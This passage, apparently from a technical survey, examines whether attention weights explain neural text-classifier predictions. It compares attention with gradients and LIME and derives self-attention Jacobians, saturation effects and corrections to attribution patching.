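The claim in the title *Attention is not Explanation* is also based on a second set of experiments. Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled a trained model's attention weights and often found little change in its output. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while keeping the output almost the same, within 0.01 for text classification. In one negative film review, the original attention fell on "waste" and the alternative attention on "was", but the output was 0.01 with both.

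In a single head with two labels, such alternative weights almost always exist. For "slow but moving", changing the weights from 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 to 0, 0.7 and 0.3 leaves f at 0.6, although most of the attention is now on "but". Wiegreffe and Pinter made this objection for longer texts in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). An average IMDB review has 179 weights, which the model combines into one number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them.

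Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using the same BiLSTM design. In the first, they fixed all attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia. On AG News it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and on 20 Newsgroups from 0.942 to 0.934. They concluded that the two news datasets can't be used to settle whether attention explains predictions, because the models do almost as well there with equal weights. This might help explain the very low τ on 20 Newsgroups, but not the τ of about 0.4 on AG News.

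Their second test measured how much attention varies between eight models that differ only in their random starting values. It varied surprisingly little on SST, but it already varied a lot on the texts about patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those texts less remarkable.

For the third test, they took attention weights from one model and imposed them on a simpler one that processes each word separately, much like Jain and Wallace's average encoder. The fourth test supplied one set of these weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole model to imitate the original model's outputs while attending as differently as possible. On IMDB they found such a model with an F1 score of 0.906, as good as the original, and a mean divergence from the original attention of 0.405, where the maximum is 0.69. They then used attention from adversarial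 models of this kind to guide the simple model, with these F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple model's own attention | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| The adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original BiLSTM's attention improved on the simple model's own attention for all four datasets, though only slightly on SST. Since the simple model has no access to a word's neighbours, the weights must carry information about the individual words, even after the BiLSTM has mixed the words together. This is compatible with a low τ, since a position can have a large weight because its word is useful, while the gradient for that word depends on the weights of many other positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter found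 the correlation experiments convincing and didn't try to overturn them.

### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided the problem of mixed hidden states by testing only whether attention weights show which inputs to the attention layer matter, whatever words those inputs came from. They set some weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings, with five or ten classes.

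For the single head with one output, we can work out what an erasure does. Removing token t changes the prediction from f to (f − α_t c_t)/(1 − α_t), so the prediction falls by

α_t (c_t − f)/(1 − α_t).

Erasing token t lowers f by the score derivative divided by 1 − α_t. In the example, erasing "moving" lowers f by 0.84/0.4 = 2.1, from 0.6 to −1.5. The attention weight alone therefore doesn't determine the effect, which also depends on c_t.

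Serrano and Smith compared attention with two rankings that use gradients. One orders the inputs by the derivative of the decision with respect to each attention weight, which corresponds to c_t in the single head. The other orders them by this derivative times the attention weight, which corresponds to α_t c_t. Neither ranking uses the gradient with respect to a word's embedding, so Serrano and Smith didn't directly test the agreement that Jain and Wallace measured.

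The next table shows the percentage of IMDB test reviews for which removing only the top-ranked token changed the decision, in models with one layer of attention over all words. The percentages are sums of figures from Serrano and Smith's detailed results.

| Encoder | Ranked by attention | Ranked by gradient | Ranked by attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 14.6 | 11.0 | 18.5 |
| Convolutional | 17.5 | 17.0 | 27.2 |
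| None | 27.9 | 11.4 | 36.8 |

The product of attention weight and gradient did best with each encoder, as one would expect if the effect of erasing a token depends on both. Ranking by gradient alone can put a token first even though its attention weight is tiny, and erasing such a token changes little. In the convolutional encoder, only a few neighbouring words influence each hidden state, and its results for attention and for the product lie between those of the other two encoders.

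Serrano and Smith also removed tokens one after another, following either the attention ranking or the gradient ranking, until the model's decision changed. In every model with an encoder, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as the gradient ranking or better. The recurrent models' decisions often didn't change until a large fraction of the tokens was gone. Serrano and Smith take this as evidence that recurrent encoders spread the information from a few words across many hidden states.

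### Training hidden states to differ

If the hidden states all point in nearly the same direction, any weighted average of them will too, so the attention weights make little difference to the output. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) measured this using conicity, the mean cosine between each hidden state and the average hidden state. Conicity was between 0.43 and 0.77 in the paper's recurrent models, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions.

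They then added conicity to the training loss, so that the model had to keep its hidden states apart. On IMDB, conicity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Agreement between attention and gradients rose on 13 of 14 datasets. They measured it by Pearson's r, because they considered τ too sensitive to the order of unimportant words:

- On SST, r rose from 0.71 to 0.83.
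- On Amazon reviews, it rose from 0.43 to 0.77.
- On 20 Newsgroups, it rose from 0.72 to 0.96.
- On SNLI, it fell from 0.58 to 0.51.

The starting r of 0.72 for 20 Newsgroups is much higher than Jain and Wallace's τ of about 0.1. The models differ, since Mohankumar and colleagues used a network that reads in one direction only, but the gap suggests that attention and gradients already agreed on a few high-scoring words and disagreed mainly about the rest. A few very large scores can also make r high by themselves, so attention and gradients probably agreed less than 0.72 implies.

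It's less obvious why the new training objective, which penalises similarity between hidden states, raises agreement. In a single head without an encoder, similar hidden states should help, because similar values of c_t would make α_t |c_t| follow attention more closely. The problem is more likely to be whatever makes the states similar. Mohankumar and colleagues suggest that each hidden state may summarise the whole text instead of its own word, which would make the terms m_it for other positions large. Penalising similarity would then reduce this mixing indirectly. This explanation fits the formula, but they measured the directions of the hidden states, not how much each word influences them.

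The new models also gave less attention to punctuation. Punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens in the Yelp reviews, but it received 28.6% of the attention in the ordinary model and 3.1% in the new one. Human judges preferred the new model's heatmaps for 72% of the Yelp reviews, which is evidence that the heatmaps are more plausible to people but doesn't show that they are more faithful to how the model makes its predictions.

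### Which words come to receive attention

Sun and Lu (2020), in *Understanding Attention for Text Classification*, mainly studied a model with no encoder, in which the embeddings serve as both keys and values. They examined two numbers for each word, an attention score (s_t here) and a polarity score (c_t). Neither score depends on the rest of the text, whereas an attention weight does. In the review "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, but "progress" received the largest weight because its score was the highest.

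The gradient of their training loss contains the factor

α_t [w + (c_t − f) q/λ],

where λ is a scaling factor that takes the place of √d. The two parts are the value term and the key term of the single-head gradient, in the special case where the key and value matrices leave the embedding unchanged.

Sun and Lu used this to work out how the scores change during training. When λ is moderate, words that appear mostly in positive or mostly in negative texts tend to gain higher attention scores than neutral words. Their polarity scores also move away from zero, in opposite directions for the two labels. When λ is very large, another part of the update can dominate and push the attention scores of positive and negative words apart.

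Their experiments matched this. With λ = 10 on SST, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones. With λ = 100, positive words had lower attention scores than neutral ones, yet accuracy fell only from 82.2% to 81.2%. With such a large λ, the attention weights are almost equal, and the model classifies texts by their average polarity score.

This may explain why τ is well above 0.5 in Jain and Wallace's average encoder. If training gives label-specific words both more attention and a larger |c_t|, the ranking by α_t |c_t| will resemble the ranking by α_t. With a very large λ, differences in |c_t| would mostly determine the ranking, and the agreement should be weaker. Sun and Lu didn't compare attention with gradients, so this remains a prediction.

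### The case for using gradients, and the move to transformers

Bastings and Filippova argued in 2020 that much of the dispute was unnecessary. Researchers who use attention as an explanation usually want to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction. Saliency methods, such as gradient-based ones, exist for this purpose and typically cover the whole computation from the embeddings to the output. Attention weights describe one step of that computation, and the encoder may already have mixed information from different words before it. Bastings and Filippova also found it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients when they could use the gradients themselves.

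This argument is strong for models whose encoder mixes context, because a word's attention weight in such models captures little of the word's influence through other positions. It applies less well to Jain and Wallace's gradients, which deliberately leave out the route through the attention weights. Bastings and Filippova also concede that some saliency methods are unreliable, and they think it is worth studying what attention does inside a model.

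They also noted that the dispute mostly concerned recurrent text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. They cited earlier work showing that random attention weights hardly affect text classification, while equal weights make machine translation substantially worse. The 2019 results may therefore come from tasks in which attention matters unusually little. A later review, *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), didn't take a position on the dispute and advised extreme care in drawing conclusions from attention patterns.

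Transformers have many heads in many layers, so a word no longer has a single attention weight. Their attention layers also move information between positions, which the BiLSTM did in the older models. The terms m_it therefore contain attention weights from earlier layers, so attention gives at least a partial record of the mixing. The τ values from 2019 are weak evidence of how well attention and gradients agree in transformers.

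Some researchers now treat attention in language models as a sign of where information could flow, without assuming that the model uses that information. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) takes this view in studying why models produce a word after being told not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received on average 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded.

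## A film-review classifier with several heads: the 2024 theorem

The single-head formula extends to models with several heads if they have only one layer of attention. Lopardo and colleagues proved this in 2024 for a film-review classifier, and used the result to argue that gradients and LIME are more informative about a prediction than attention weights are. Their gradient formula is correct for every word in a review, but some of their conclusions don't follow from it, and their formula for LIME has problems.

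### The classifier

Each of the K heads has its own query, key and value matrices and its own final vector w. All heads use the same embeddings and take their query from the special classification token. The output of head i is f_i = Σ_t α_it c_it, where α_it and c_it are the values of α_t and c_t in that head. The prediction f is the average of the K outputs.

Lopardo and colleagues trained the model on 20,000 IMDb reviews and set aside 5,000 for validation and 25,000 for testing. Embeddings have 128 entries, and keys and values have 64. The model cuts longer reviews to 256 positions and fills shorter ones to that length with a placeholder token, which also receives attention. If all positions received equal attention, the words of a 99-word review would get 39% of it.

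The model has no skip connections, which in an ordinary transformer add a layer's input to its output, and the softmax is its only non-linear part. Lopardo and colleagues tried skip connections and saw no improvement. In a one-layer model, a skip connection would only add the classification token's own embedding to the output. That embedding doesn't depend on the words, so the formula for the words wouldn't change.

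### The gradient as an average over heads

Because the prediction is an average of the heads' outputs, its gradient is the average of their gradients. This is Theorem 4.1, which in the present notation is

∇f = (1/K) Σ_i α_it g_it, with g_it = r_v,i + (c_it − f_i) r_k,i.

Here r_v,i and r_k,i are head i's versions of the vectors r_v and r_k from the single-head formula. We call r_v,i the head's readout vector because moving a token's embedding in this direction most increases what the token's value contributes.

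Lopardo and colleagues also checked the formula numerically in a version of the model with 80-dimensional embeddings, and report that it holds. Their published code, *attention meets xai*, includes a script for larger checks. Since the formula is exact, these checks are mainly useful for finding mistakes in the algebra or the code.

The theorem covers every token, but its proof treats the query as a constant, so the formula lacks a query term for the classification token. This omission matters little here, because people who want an explanation of a review usually want scores for its words.

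### Which summaries of the gradient follow attention

Because the gradient is roughly linear in the attention weights, Lopardo and colleagues infer that average attention correlates with the mean of the gradient's entries and with its L1 norm, a correlation Jain and Wallace had required of a good explanation. They say the same does not hold for the L2 norm or for maximum attention, and they warn that these results may not hold for deeper models.

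With one head, the gradient is α_t g_t. Both norms contain the factor α_t, so there is no reason in the formula to treat them differently. Average and maximum attention are also the same. If every token's c_t equals the average f, then g_t is the same vector for all tokens and both norms are exactly proportional to attention. The mean of the gradient's entries is also proportional to attention, but the constant can be negative, in which case the most attended token has the lowest score.

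With several heads, the gradient is a weighted sum of different vectors, and the link to average attention can fail for any summary. Suppose that a model has two heads and a text has three tokens, A, B and C. To keep the example simple, let all tokens have the same c within each head, so that the key terms vanish. The first head's readout vector has length 1, and the table shows what happens to the L2 norm for different choices of the second:

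| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in head 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Attention in head 2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Average attention | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient norm, identical readout vectors | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Gradient norm, second vector three times as long | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gradient norm, perpendicular vectors of equal length | 0.283 | 0.292 | 0.158 |
| Gradient norm, opposite vectors of equal length | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

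A and B have the same average attention throughout, but their gradients have the same norm only when the readout vectors are identical. When the vectors are opposite, the two heads cancel out and every entry of A's gradient is zero. The mean, both norms and gradient × input are therefore zero for A, even though no token has more average attention than A.

The L1 norm of a weighted sum of a token's vectors g_it equals the weighted sum of their L1 norms if the vectors have matching signs in every entry. The L2 norm adds up this way only if the vectors point in the same direction. In the perpendicular case, the L1 norm exactly equals average attention if each readout vector has a single positive entry and zeros elsewhere. But this equality depends on the choice of axes. If we rotate both readout vectors by 45 degrees, the L1 norms become 0.283, 0.354 and 0.212, and A and B no longer tie.

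In a trained model with 128-entry embeddings, the heads' vectors seem unlikely to have matching signs in every entry unless they are nearly parallel. If the entries of a gradient look like random draws from a bell curve, its L1 norm is about nine times its L2 norm, give or take two or three per cent. The two norms would then rank tokens in almost the same order, so if one correlated with attention, the other would too.

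Two tokens can have the same average attention but different gradient norms if one token's attention is concentrated in one head and the other's is spread over several. Suppose six heads have perpendicular readout vectors of equal length, again without key terms. A token with a weight of 0.6 in one head and zero in the others has the same average attention, 0.1, as a token with a weight of 0.1 in every head, but its gradient norm is 2.4 times as large. How closely the norm follows average attention in a real classifier therefore depends on the directions and lengths of the trained readout vectors, which the theorem does not restrict.

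Lopardo and colleagues also see it as an advantage of gradients that a token with positive attention can get a negative score. Their example is a single head in which the token's value is typical (close to the average), so that only the value term α_t r_v remains. But r_v is the same for every word in every review, so if the score is the mean of the gradient's entries, all typical words get the same sign, whether the word is "wonderful" or "awful". The sign in this example depends only on the model's parameters. Gradient × input avoids this because it also depends on the embedding.

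Slides from January 2025 summarise the gradient result by saying that a token contributes if it has attention and its value deviates from the average. This is too strong as a description of the formula, because a token with exactly the average value has no key term but still has the value term.

### What LIME measures in the same classifier

LIME makes many copies of a text with randomly chosen words removed and records the model's prediction for each copy. It then fits a linear model to these predictions, using the presence or absence of each word as the inputs and giving more weight to copies closer to the original. Each word's coefficient is its score. Lopardo and colleagues analyse a version that removes a word by replacing every occurrence with a token that stands for unknown words.

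Their Theorem 5.1 approximates the scores that LIME approaches when it uses very many copies and gives them nearly equal weight. It assumes that all the words in the text are different, that the values and exponentiated scores stay within fixed bounds, and that the text is short compared with the number of positions available. The score of word t is then approximately

(3/2) (1/K) Σ_i (α_it c_it − α′_it c′_it).

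The symbols with a prime describe the replacement token. This token would contribute c′_it per unit of attention at position t, and position t would receive attention α′_it if the token filled every position.

The product α_it c_it also appears in gradient × input, which for one head is α_t c_t + α_t s_t (c_t − f). But LIME compares the word with a replacement, while gradient × input multiplies the term from the key by the word's score. Lopardo and colleagues point out that LIME gives a word an attribution near zero if its replacement would contribute about as much, so the choice of replacement token matters.

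The theorem contains at least one misprint. For a text of T_max^ε words in a model with T_max positions, where ε is between 0 and 1, the printed error is of order T_max raised to the larger of 2 − ε and 3/2. This error could grow without limit as T_max increases. The proof has errors of order T_max^(−3/2) and T_max^(ε−2), so the printed exponent has evidently lost its minus sign, and the intended error is presumably the larger of the two in the proof. In their 2025 slides, Lopardo and colleagues give the formula with an "approximately equal" sign and no error term.

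Restoring the minus sign doesn't fully repair the result, however. We checked two simple single-head cases ourselves, and they show why.

In the first case, every position always receives equal attention and the replacement token contributes nothing. Each word that is present then adds a fixed amount, α_t c_t, to the prediction. LIME fits a sum of this kind, so with enough copies and no penalty on large coefficients it recovers α_t c_t. The formula gives 3/2 times that amount. The extra factor seems to come from a step in the proof that treats every number of removed words as equally likely, even given that word t remains in the text. But a word is more likely to remain when LIME removes few words, and using the correct probabilities gives a factor of 1 instead of 3/2.

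In the second case, every word contributes 1 per unit of attention, and so does the replacement token. The prediction is therefore 1 for every copy of the text, and LIME scores every word zero. The formula instead gives 1.5 (α_t − α′_t), which is zero only if the word and its replacement receive equal attention. The proof leaves out the small change that one word's presence makes to the attention on every other position. There are T_max positions, so together these changes can be as large as the term that the theorem keeps.

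If we include those changes, the score for one head and a text that is short compared with T_max becomes approximately

α_t (c_t − f) − α′_t (c′_t − f).

The first part is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the word's score, and the second is the same expression for the replacement. So LIME, like the key term, compares a word with the average. Lopardo and colleagues consider it a strength of LIME that attention to a word has no influence when c_t is zero. Under the corrected formula, such a word can still matter, because it may draw more attention away from other words than its replacement would.

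The published formula still fitted the trained classifier fairly well. Lopardo and colleagues show a close match for a negative review of 99 different words. Across the test set, the L2 distance between the predicted and actual lists of LIME scores averaged 0.808, with a standard deviation of 0.219. Spread evenly over 99 words, that is an error of about 0.08 per word, on a plot whose axis runs from −1.5 to 1. The missing part of the formula is small when each head's output is near zero. The factor of 3/2 may also partly make up for an effect in long reviews. If the replacement token attracts less attention than ordinary words, removing many words leaves more attention for the rest, which makes their LIME scores larger.

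### Do signed scores have the right sign?

Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient-based and perturbation-based methods can offer more valuable insights than attention, partly because attention weights are never negative. A signed score is an improvement only if its sign is usually right, which Liu and colleagues designed their faithfulness violation test to measure.

As in the earlier figures for raw attention, a violation means that replacing the top-scoring token moved the model's confidence in the opposite direction from what the score's sign implies. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three kinds of replacement: deleting the token, setting the attention on it to zero, and replacing it with a mask token.

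They ran the test on two groups of models. The first group consists of older models with an attention mechanism, mostly on top of a recurrent or convolutional encoder. The second consists of two transformers that answer questions about images, VisualBERT and LXMERT. The average violation rates were as follows:

| Method | Older attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5% | 46.8% |
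| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Gradient × input | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Attention × its gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Attention × its gradient, combined over all layers | not applicable | 21.2% |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a neutral input to the real one. In the last two rows, "its gradient" means the derivative of the prediction with respect to the attention weight.

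In the older models, the results support the case for signed scores. Gradient × input had the wrong sign for the top token far less often than raw attention did, and it beat raw attention on all four of the other faithfulness measures that Liu and colleagues used. In the transformers, gradient × input did no better than random scores on the sign test, and raw attention beat it on all four other measures. Raw attention's comprehensiveness, which should be high, was 0.136, compared with 0.090 for gradient × input.

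The transformers themselves may not be responsible, because Liu and colleagues tested transformers only on questions about images. But they also added non-linear layers to older models that classify Yelp and SST reviews, and found that violations generally increased with depth for almost all methods. The advantage Lopardo and colleagues see in gradient × input may therefore apply mainly to shallow models like their own. Combining attention with its gradient worked better in both groups of models.

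The violation rates also depend on the type of replacement, even in a single head. Suppose one token has 0.8 of the attention and a c_t of 0.5, while the other has 0.2 and a c_t of 1.5. The prediction is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7, so the first token has the larger α_t c_t. Setting the attention on it to zero moves all attention to the second token and raises the prediction to 1.5, which counts as a violation because the first token had a positive score. But if we replace the first token with a mask token that has the same attention score and a c_t of zero, the prediction falls to 0.3, and there is no violation.

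Both results describe the model correctly. The first token contributes a positive amount, but less per unit of attention than the average, so its effect depends on whether its attention moves elsewhere. A violation therefore does not always mean that the explanation is wrong. Such cases probably explain only a small part of the difference between gradient × input and the better methods, since all methods were tested with the same three replacements.

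### A classifier with six layers

Lopardo and colleagues also trained a classifier with six layers and six heads per layer on IMDb, for which they have no exact formula. Its accuracy was 82.22%. They compared LIME scores with the first layer's attention weights, averaged over heads, for the same 99-word negative review as before.

Pearson's r between attention and the LIME scores was −0.424, but it was 0.672 when the absolute values of the LIME scores were used. The paper attributes the negative sign to the review's negative classification, which makes sense if the words with the most attention lowered the prediction. If so, the correlation should be positive for a positive review.

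They describe the rankings as closely aligned in absolute value, and take the result as a sign that attention and LIME remain significantly related in deeper models. This is a lot to conclude from one review. An r of 0.672 means a straight line accounts for about 45% of the variance, and a few words with large scores could produce much of that. The comparison also uses only the first layer, so it doesn't show how attention in the other five layers relates to LIME.

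Repeating the comparison on many reviews, with gradients as well as LIME, would be useful. Lopardo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that broader experiments were under way. In their January 2025 slides, they still listed skip connections, more non-linearities and more layers as future work.

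## Self-attention, where each token also supplies a query

The words in the film-review classifier didn't supply the query, so their gradients had no query term. In an ordinary self-attention layer, every token supplies a query and has its own output. Changing a token's embedding therefore also changes how that token distributes its attention, which adds a query term to its gradient. This term can be large even if the token receives almost no attention.

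### The full Jacobian

Let q_i = W_q e_i be token i's query, α_iu the attention weight from token i to token u, and o_i = Σ_u α_iu v_u token i's output. Each token now has its own output, so the derivatives form a Jacobian, a matrix that relates every output to every embedding.

Suppose we add a small vector δ_u to each embedding e_u. The score of token u for query i then changes for two reasons, because both the key and the query move:

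ds_iu = (q_i·W_k δ_u + k_u·W_q δ_i)/√d.

Applying the product rule and the softmax derivative as before, the output o_i changes by the sum of

- the value term, Σ_u α_iu W_v δ_u,
- the key term, (1/√d) Σ_u α_iu (v_u − o_i)(q_i·W_k δ_u), and
- the query term, (1/√d) Σ_u α_iu (v_u − o_i)(k_u·W_q δ_i).

*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) states this formula as a lemma and also gives a version for masked self-attention, which language models use to generate text. With masking, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the sums stop at u = i. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output has no key or query term.

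An earlier form of the Jacobian comes from Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*. They leave out the value matrix and give a separate formula for each pair of tokens. If every embedding is a single number x and the score of token j for query i is a·x_i·x_j, their formula becomes

∂o_i/∂x_j = α_ij + a α_ij (x_j − o_i) x_i + 1[i = j] a Σ_u α_iu (x_u − o_i) x_u.

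The three parts are again the value, key and query terms. The query term appears only when we differentiate a token's output with respect to its own embedding.

Now suppose that the model reads its prediction f = w·o_i from a single position, as a language model does when it predicts the next word from the last token. For every other token, the gradient is the one we derived for a fixed query. The token that supplies the query has an additional term,

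(1/√d) Σ_t α_t (c_t − f) W_q^T k_t,

where the sum runs over all tokens and α_t is the attention that this query gives to token t.

### The query term as a covariance

Since the score derivatives α_t (c_t − f) add up to zero, we can subtract the average key k̄ = Σ_t α_t k_t from every key without changing the sum:

Σ_t α_t (c_t − f) k_t = Σ_t α_t (c_t − f)(k_t − k̄).

This is the covariance between keys and contributions when we draw token t with probability α_t. It is large if tokens with above-average contributions have different keys from tokens with below-average ones. Moving the query towards the keys of the first group then shifts attention to those tokens and raises the prediction.

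The attention weight of the token that supplies the query is only one of the weights in this sum. To see what follows, add a full stop to "slow but moving" and let it supply the query. Take keys with a single entry and a query equal to 1, so that each key equals its score. The full stop gets a key of −5 and a c_t of 0, which leaves the other attention weights practically unchanged. The query term is then about −0.78 × 1.10 + 0.84 × 1.79 ≈ 0.65 times W_q^T. If the vectors W_v^T w, W_k^T q and W_q^T all have length 1 and the first two are perpendicular, the gradient norms are as follows:

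| Token | Attention weight | Gradient norm | Gradient norm with frozen attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| slow | 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.3 |
| but | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| moving | 0.6 | 1.03 | 0.6 |
| . | 0.0007 | 0.65 | 0.0007 |

The full stop receives far less attention than "but", yet its gradient is more than five times as long. Freezing attention removes almost all of that gradient. The last token of a language model may also have a large gradient despite receiving little attention, since it supplies the query for the next-word prediction whether or not it attends to itself. Skip connections also carry its embedding forward around attention. It therefore makes sense to leave out the last token, or report it separately, when comparing attention with gradients in such a model.

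The query term vanishes in three cases:

- All the attention is on one token. Then f equals that token's c_t.
- All the keys are equal. The attention weights are then equal whatever the query is.
- All the contributions c_t are equal, so that moving attention has no effect on the prediction.

The keys or contributions need to be equal only among the tokens that receive attention. The key term also vanishes in the first and third cases, but equal keys don't remove it, because changing one token's key would make that key differ from the others.

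Adding the same vector to every key doesn't affect the query term either. Castin and colleagues note that a bias in the keys doesn't change the layer's output, because it adds the same amount to all the scores for a given query. In the 16-bit training described earlier, rounding errors broke this cancellation.

### How large the Jacobian can get

Kim and colleagues used the query term to prove that self-attention is not Lipschitz, which means that no constant limits how fast its output can change relative to its input. When each embedding is a single number, keys and values are the same up to a constant factor, so the covariance becomes a variance. Take three tokens with embeddings 0, 10 and −10, and let a = 1. The first token's query is zero, so its attention weights are all 1/3. The derivative of its output with respect to its own embedding is 1/3 from the value term, 0 from the key term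 and 200/3 from the query term, or 67 in total. Multiplying the other two embeddings by ten multiplies the query term by a hundred.

Real transformers limit the size of the embeddings with normalisation layers. Castin and colleagues prove that if no embedding is longer than some fixed R, the norm of the Jacobian (the largest factor by which it can stretch a small change to the input) grows at most like √n with the number of tokens n. They measured slower growth, close to n^(1/4), on texts of up to 100 tokens in two versions of BERT and in a GPT-2 model with random weights. In the trained GPT-2, the norm could grow faster than √n. They attribute this to the size of the embeddings varying with the length of the text.

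These figures measure how all n outputs respond together. If every position attends to the same token, for example, changing that token changes every output, and the norm of the value term grows like √n. But a prediction read from a single position doesn't necessarily become more sensitive as the text gets longer.

The bound from Castin and colleagues doesn't depend on how the attention is distributed. To take this into account, Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, studied the Jacobian of the softmax, which contains the derivatives ∂α_u/∂s_t. If a and b are the largest and second-largest attention weights, they prove that its norm is at least b and at most a(1 − a + b). Here are some examples, in which we calculated the exact norms for comparison:

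| Attention weights | Lower bound | Exact norm | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 0.9975, 0.0025 | 0.0025 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| 100 equal weights | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The weights respond most strongly when two tokens share all of the attention. In ViT-L, a transformer that classifies images, the upper bound exceeded the exact norm by 3.5% on average, compared with 85% for the best earlier bound tested.

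Yudin and colleagues then bound the Jacobian of the whole attention head. In their formula, the softmax norm multiplies only the key and query terms, so attention concentrated on a single token makes those terms small but leaves the value term intact.

They also expect gradients to fade when attention is nearly uniform, but this is less certain for the query term. With n equal weights, the softmax norm is 1/n, and so is the factor α_t in each token's key term. The query term, however, is a covariance over all the tokens, which doesn't shrink as n grows if the tokens remain equally varied. In Kim and colleagues' example, attention is exactly uniform, yet the query term can be arbitrarily large. The new bound allows for this because it also contains the squared norm of the whole input matrix, which can grow in proportion to n.

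Yudin and colleagues tested whether the attention distribution affects a whole model by adding a training penalty that pushes attention towards either extreme. With the penalty, a vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small images, fell from 91.1% to 88.8%. Its accuracy under PGD, a gradient-based attack that changes pixels slightly to cause errors, rose from 27.5% to 32.6%. Under the stronger AutoAttack, with the same limit on the size of pixel changes, it rose only from 2.1% to 3.6%. Some of the gain against PGD may have occurred only because the gradients became less useful to the attacker.

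### Saturated attention

When one token has nearly all of the attention, the softmax is saturated and the derivative with respect to any score is close to zero. A larger change to the scores can still matter a great deal. Suppose two tokens have c = (1, 0), and the first token's score is 6 higher than the second's. The attention weights are 0.9975 and 0.0025, and f is 0.9975. The derivative of f with respect to the first score is

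0.9975 × (1 − 0.9975) ≈ 0.0025.

The next table compares what this derivative predicts with what actually happens when we lower the first token's score:

| Decrease in score | Linear estimate of the change in f | True change in f |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.005 | −0.016 |
| 6 | −0.015 | −0.498 |
| 12 | −0.030 | −0.995 |

The largest decrease reverses the two attention weights, and the linear estimate misses 97% of the effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that, to first order in the score, a small attention weight α becomes large only once the score has changed by about log(1/α). For the second token here, log(1/0.0025) is 6, and a change of 6 makes the two weights equal.

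The small derivative is accurate even for a large change to one score in attention self-repair, but only for small changes under saturation.

When attention saturates, the key and query terms of the gradient vanish and the value term remains. Castin and colleagues show this by multiplying all embeddings by a growing factor R. The scores grow like R², so except in rare cases each query's attention ends up entirely on one token. The key and query terms also contain a factor of R², but they vanish because the attention weights on the other tokens shrink exponentially. In this limit, freezing attention no longer changes the gradient. Castin and colleagues consider the limit oversimplified, since real attention usually falls on more than one token.

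Saturation also slows training, because the queries and keys receive almost no gradient. To avoid this, *LASER* (2024) applies attention to the exponentials of the values and takes the logarithm of the result.

### Missed components in attribution patching

Researchers often use activation patching to find out which parts of a language model produce a certain behaviour. They run the model on two prompts, such as "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". Then they repeat the first run with one internal quantity replaced by its value from the second, and measure how much the output changes. Each replacement needs its own run of the model. Chinchilla 70B, a language model from DeepMind, has 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron separately at every position.

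Attribution patching (AtP) estimates all these effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. For each quantity, it multiplies the difference in value between the two forward passes by the gradient of the output with respect to that quantity. This is the same kind of linear estimate that failed in the two-token example.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, using models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For the city prompts in the largest model, they ranked attention components by estimated effect and compared this with the ranking by true effect. AtP ranked many important components far too low, especially keys and queries. In many of these cases, patching the key or query greatly changed an attention weight, which suggests that saturation was responsible.

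Their correction recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. If α′_u are the new attention weights, the estimated effect for one query is

Σ_u (α′_u − α_u) ∂f/∂α_u.

In the two-token example, this gives −0.995 × 1 + 0.995 × 0 = −0.995, which is exact because a single head's output is linear in its attention weights. In a deep model, the later layers are still approximated linearly.

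For queries, the correction costs about as much as computing attention once more. For keys, the obvious method takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length, because each key affects many queries and each query has a weight for every token. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square. The single head shows why this is possible. Patching one key changes only one score per query, so all the other weights keep their proportions, and the prediction changes by

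(α′_t − α_t)(c_t − f)/(1 − α_t).

Once we know f, each combination of key and query takes only a few operations. In total, correcting all keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes.

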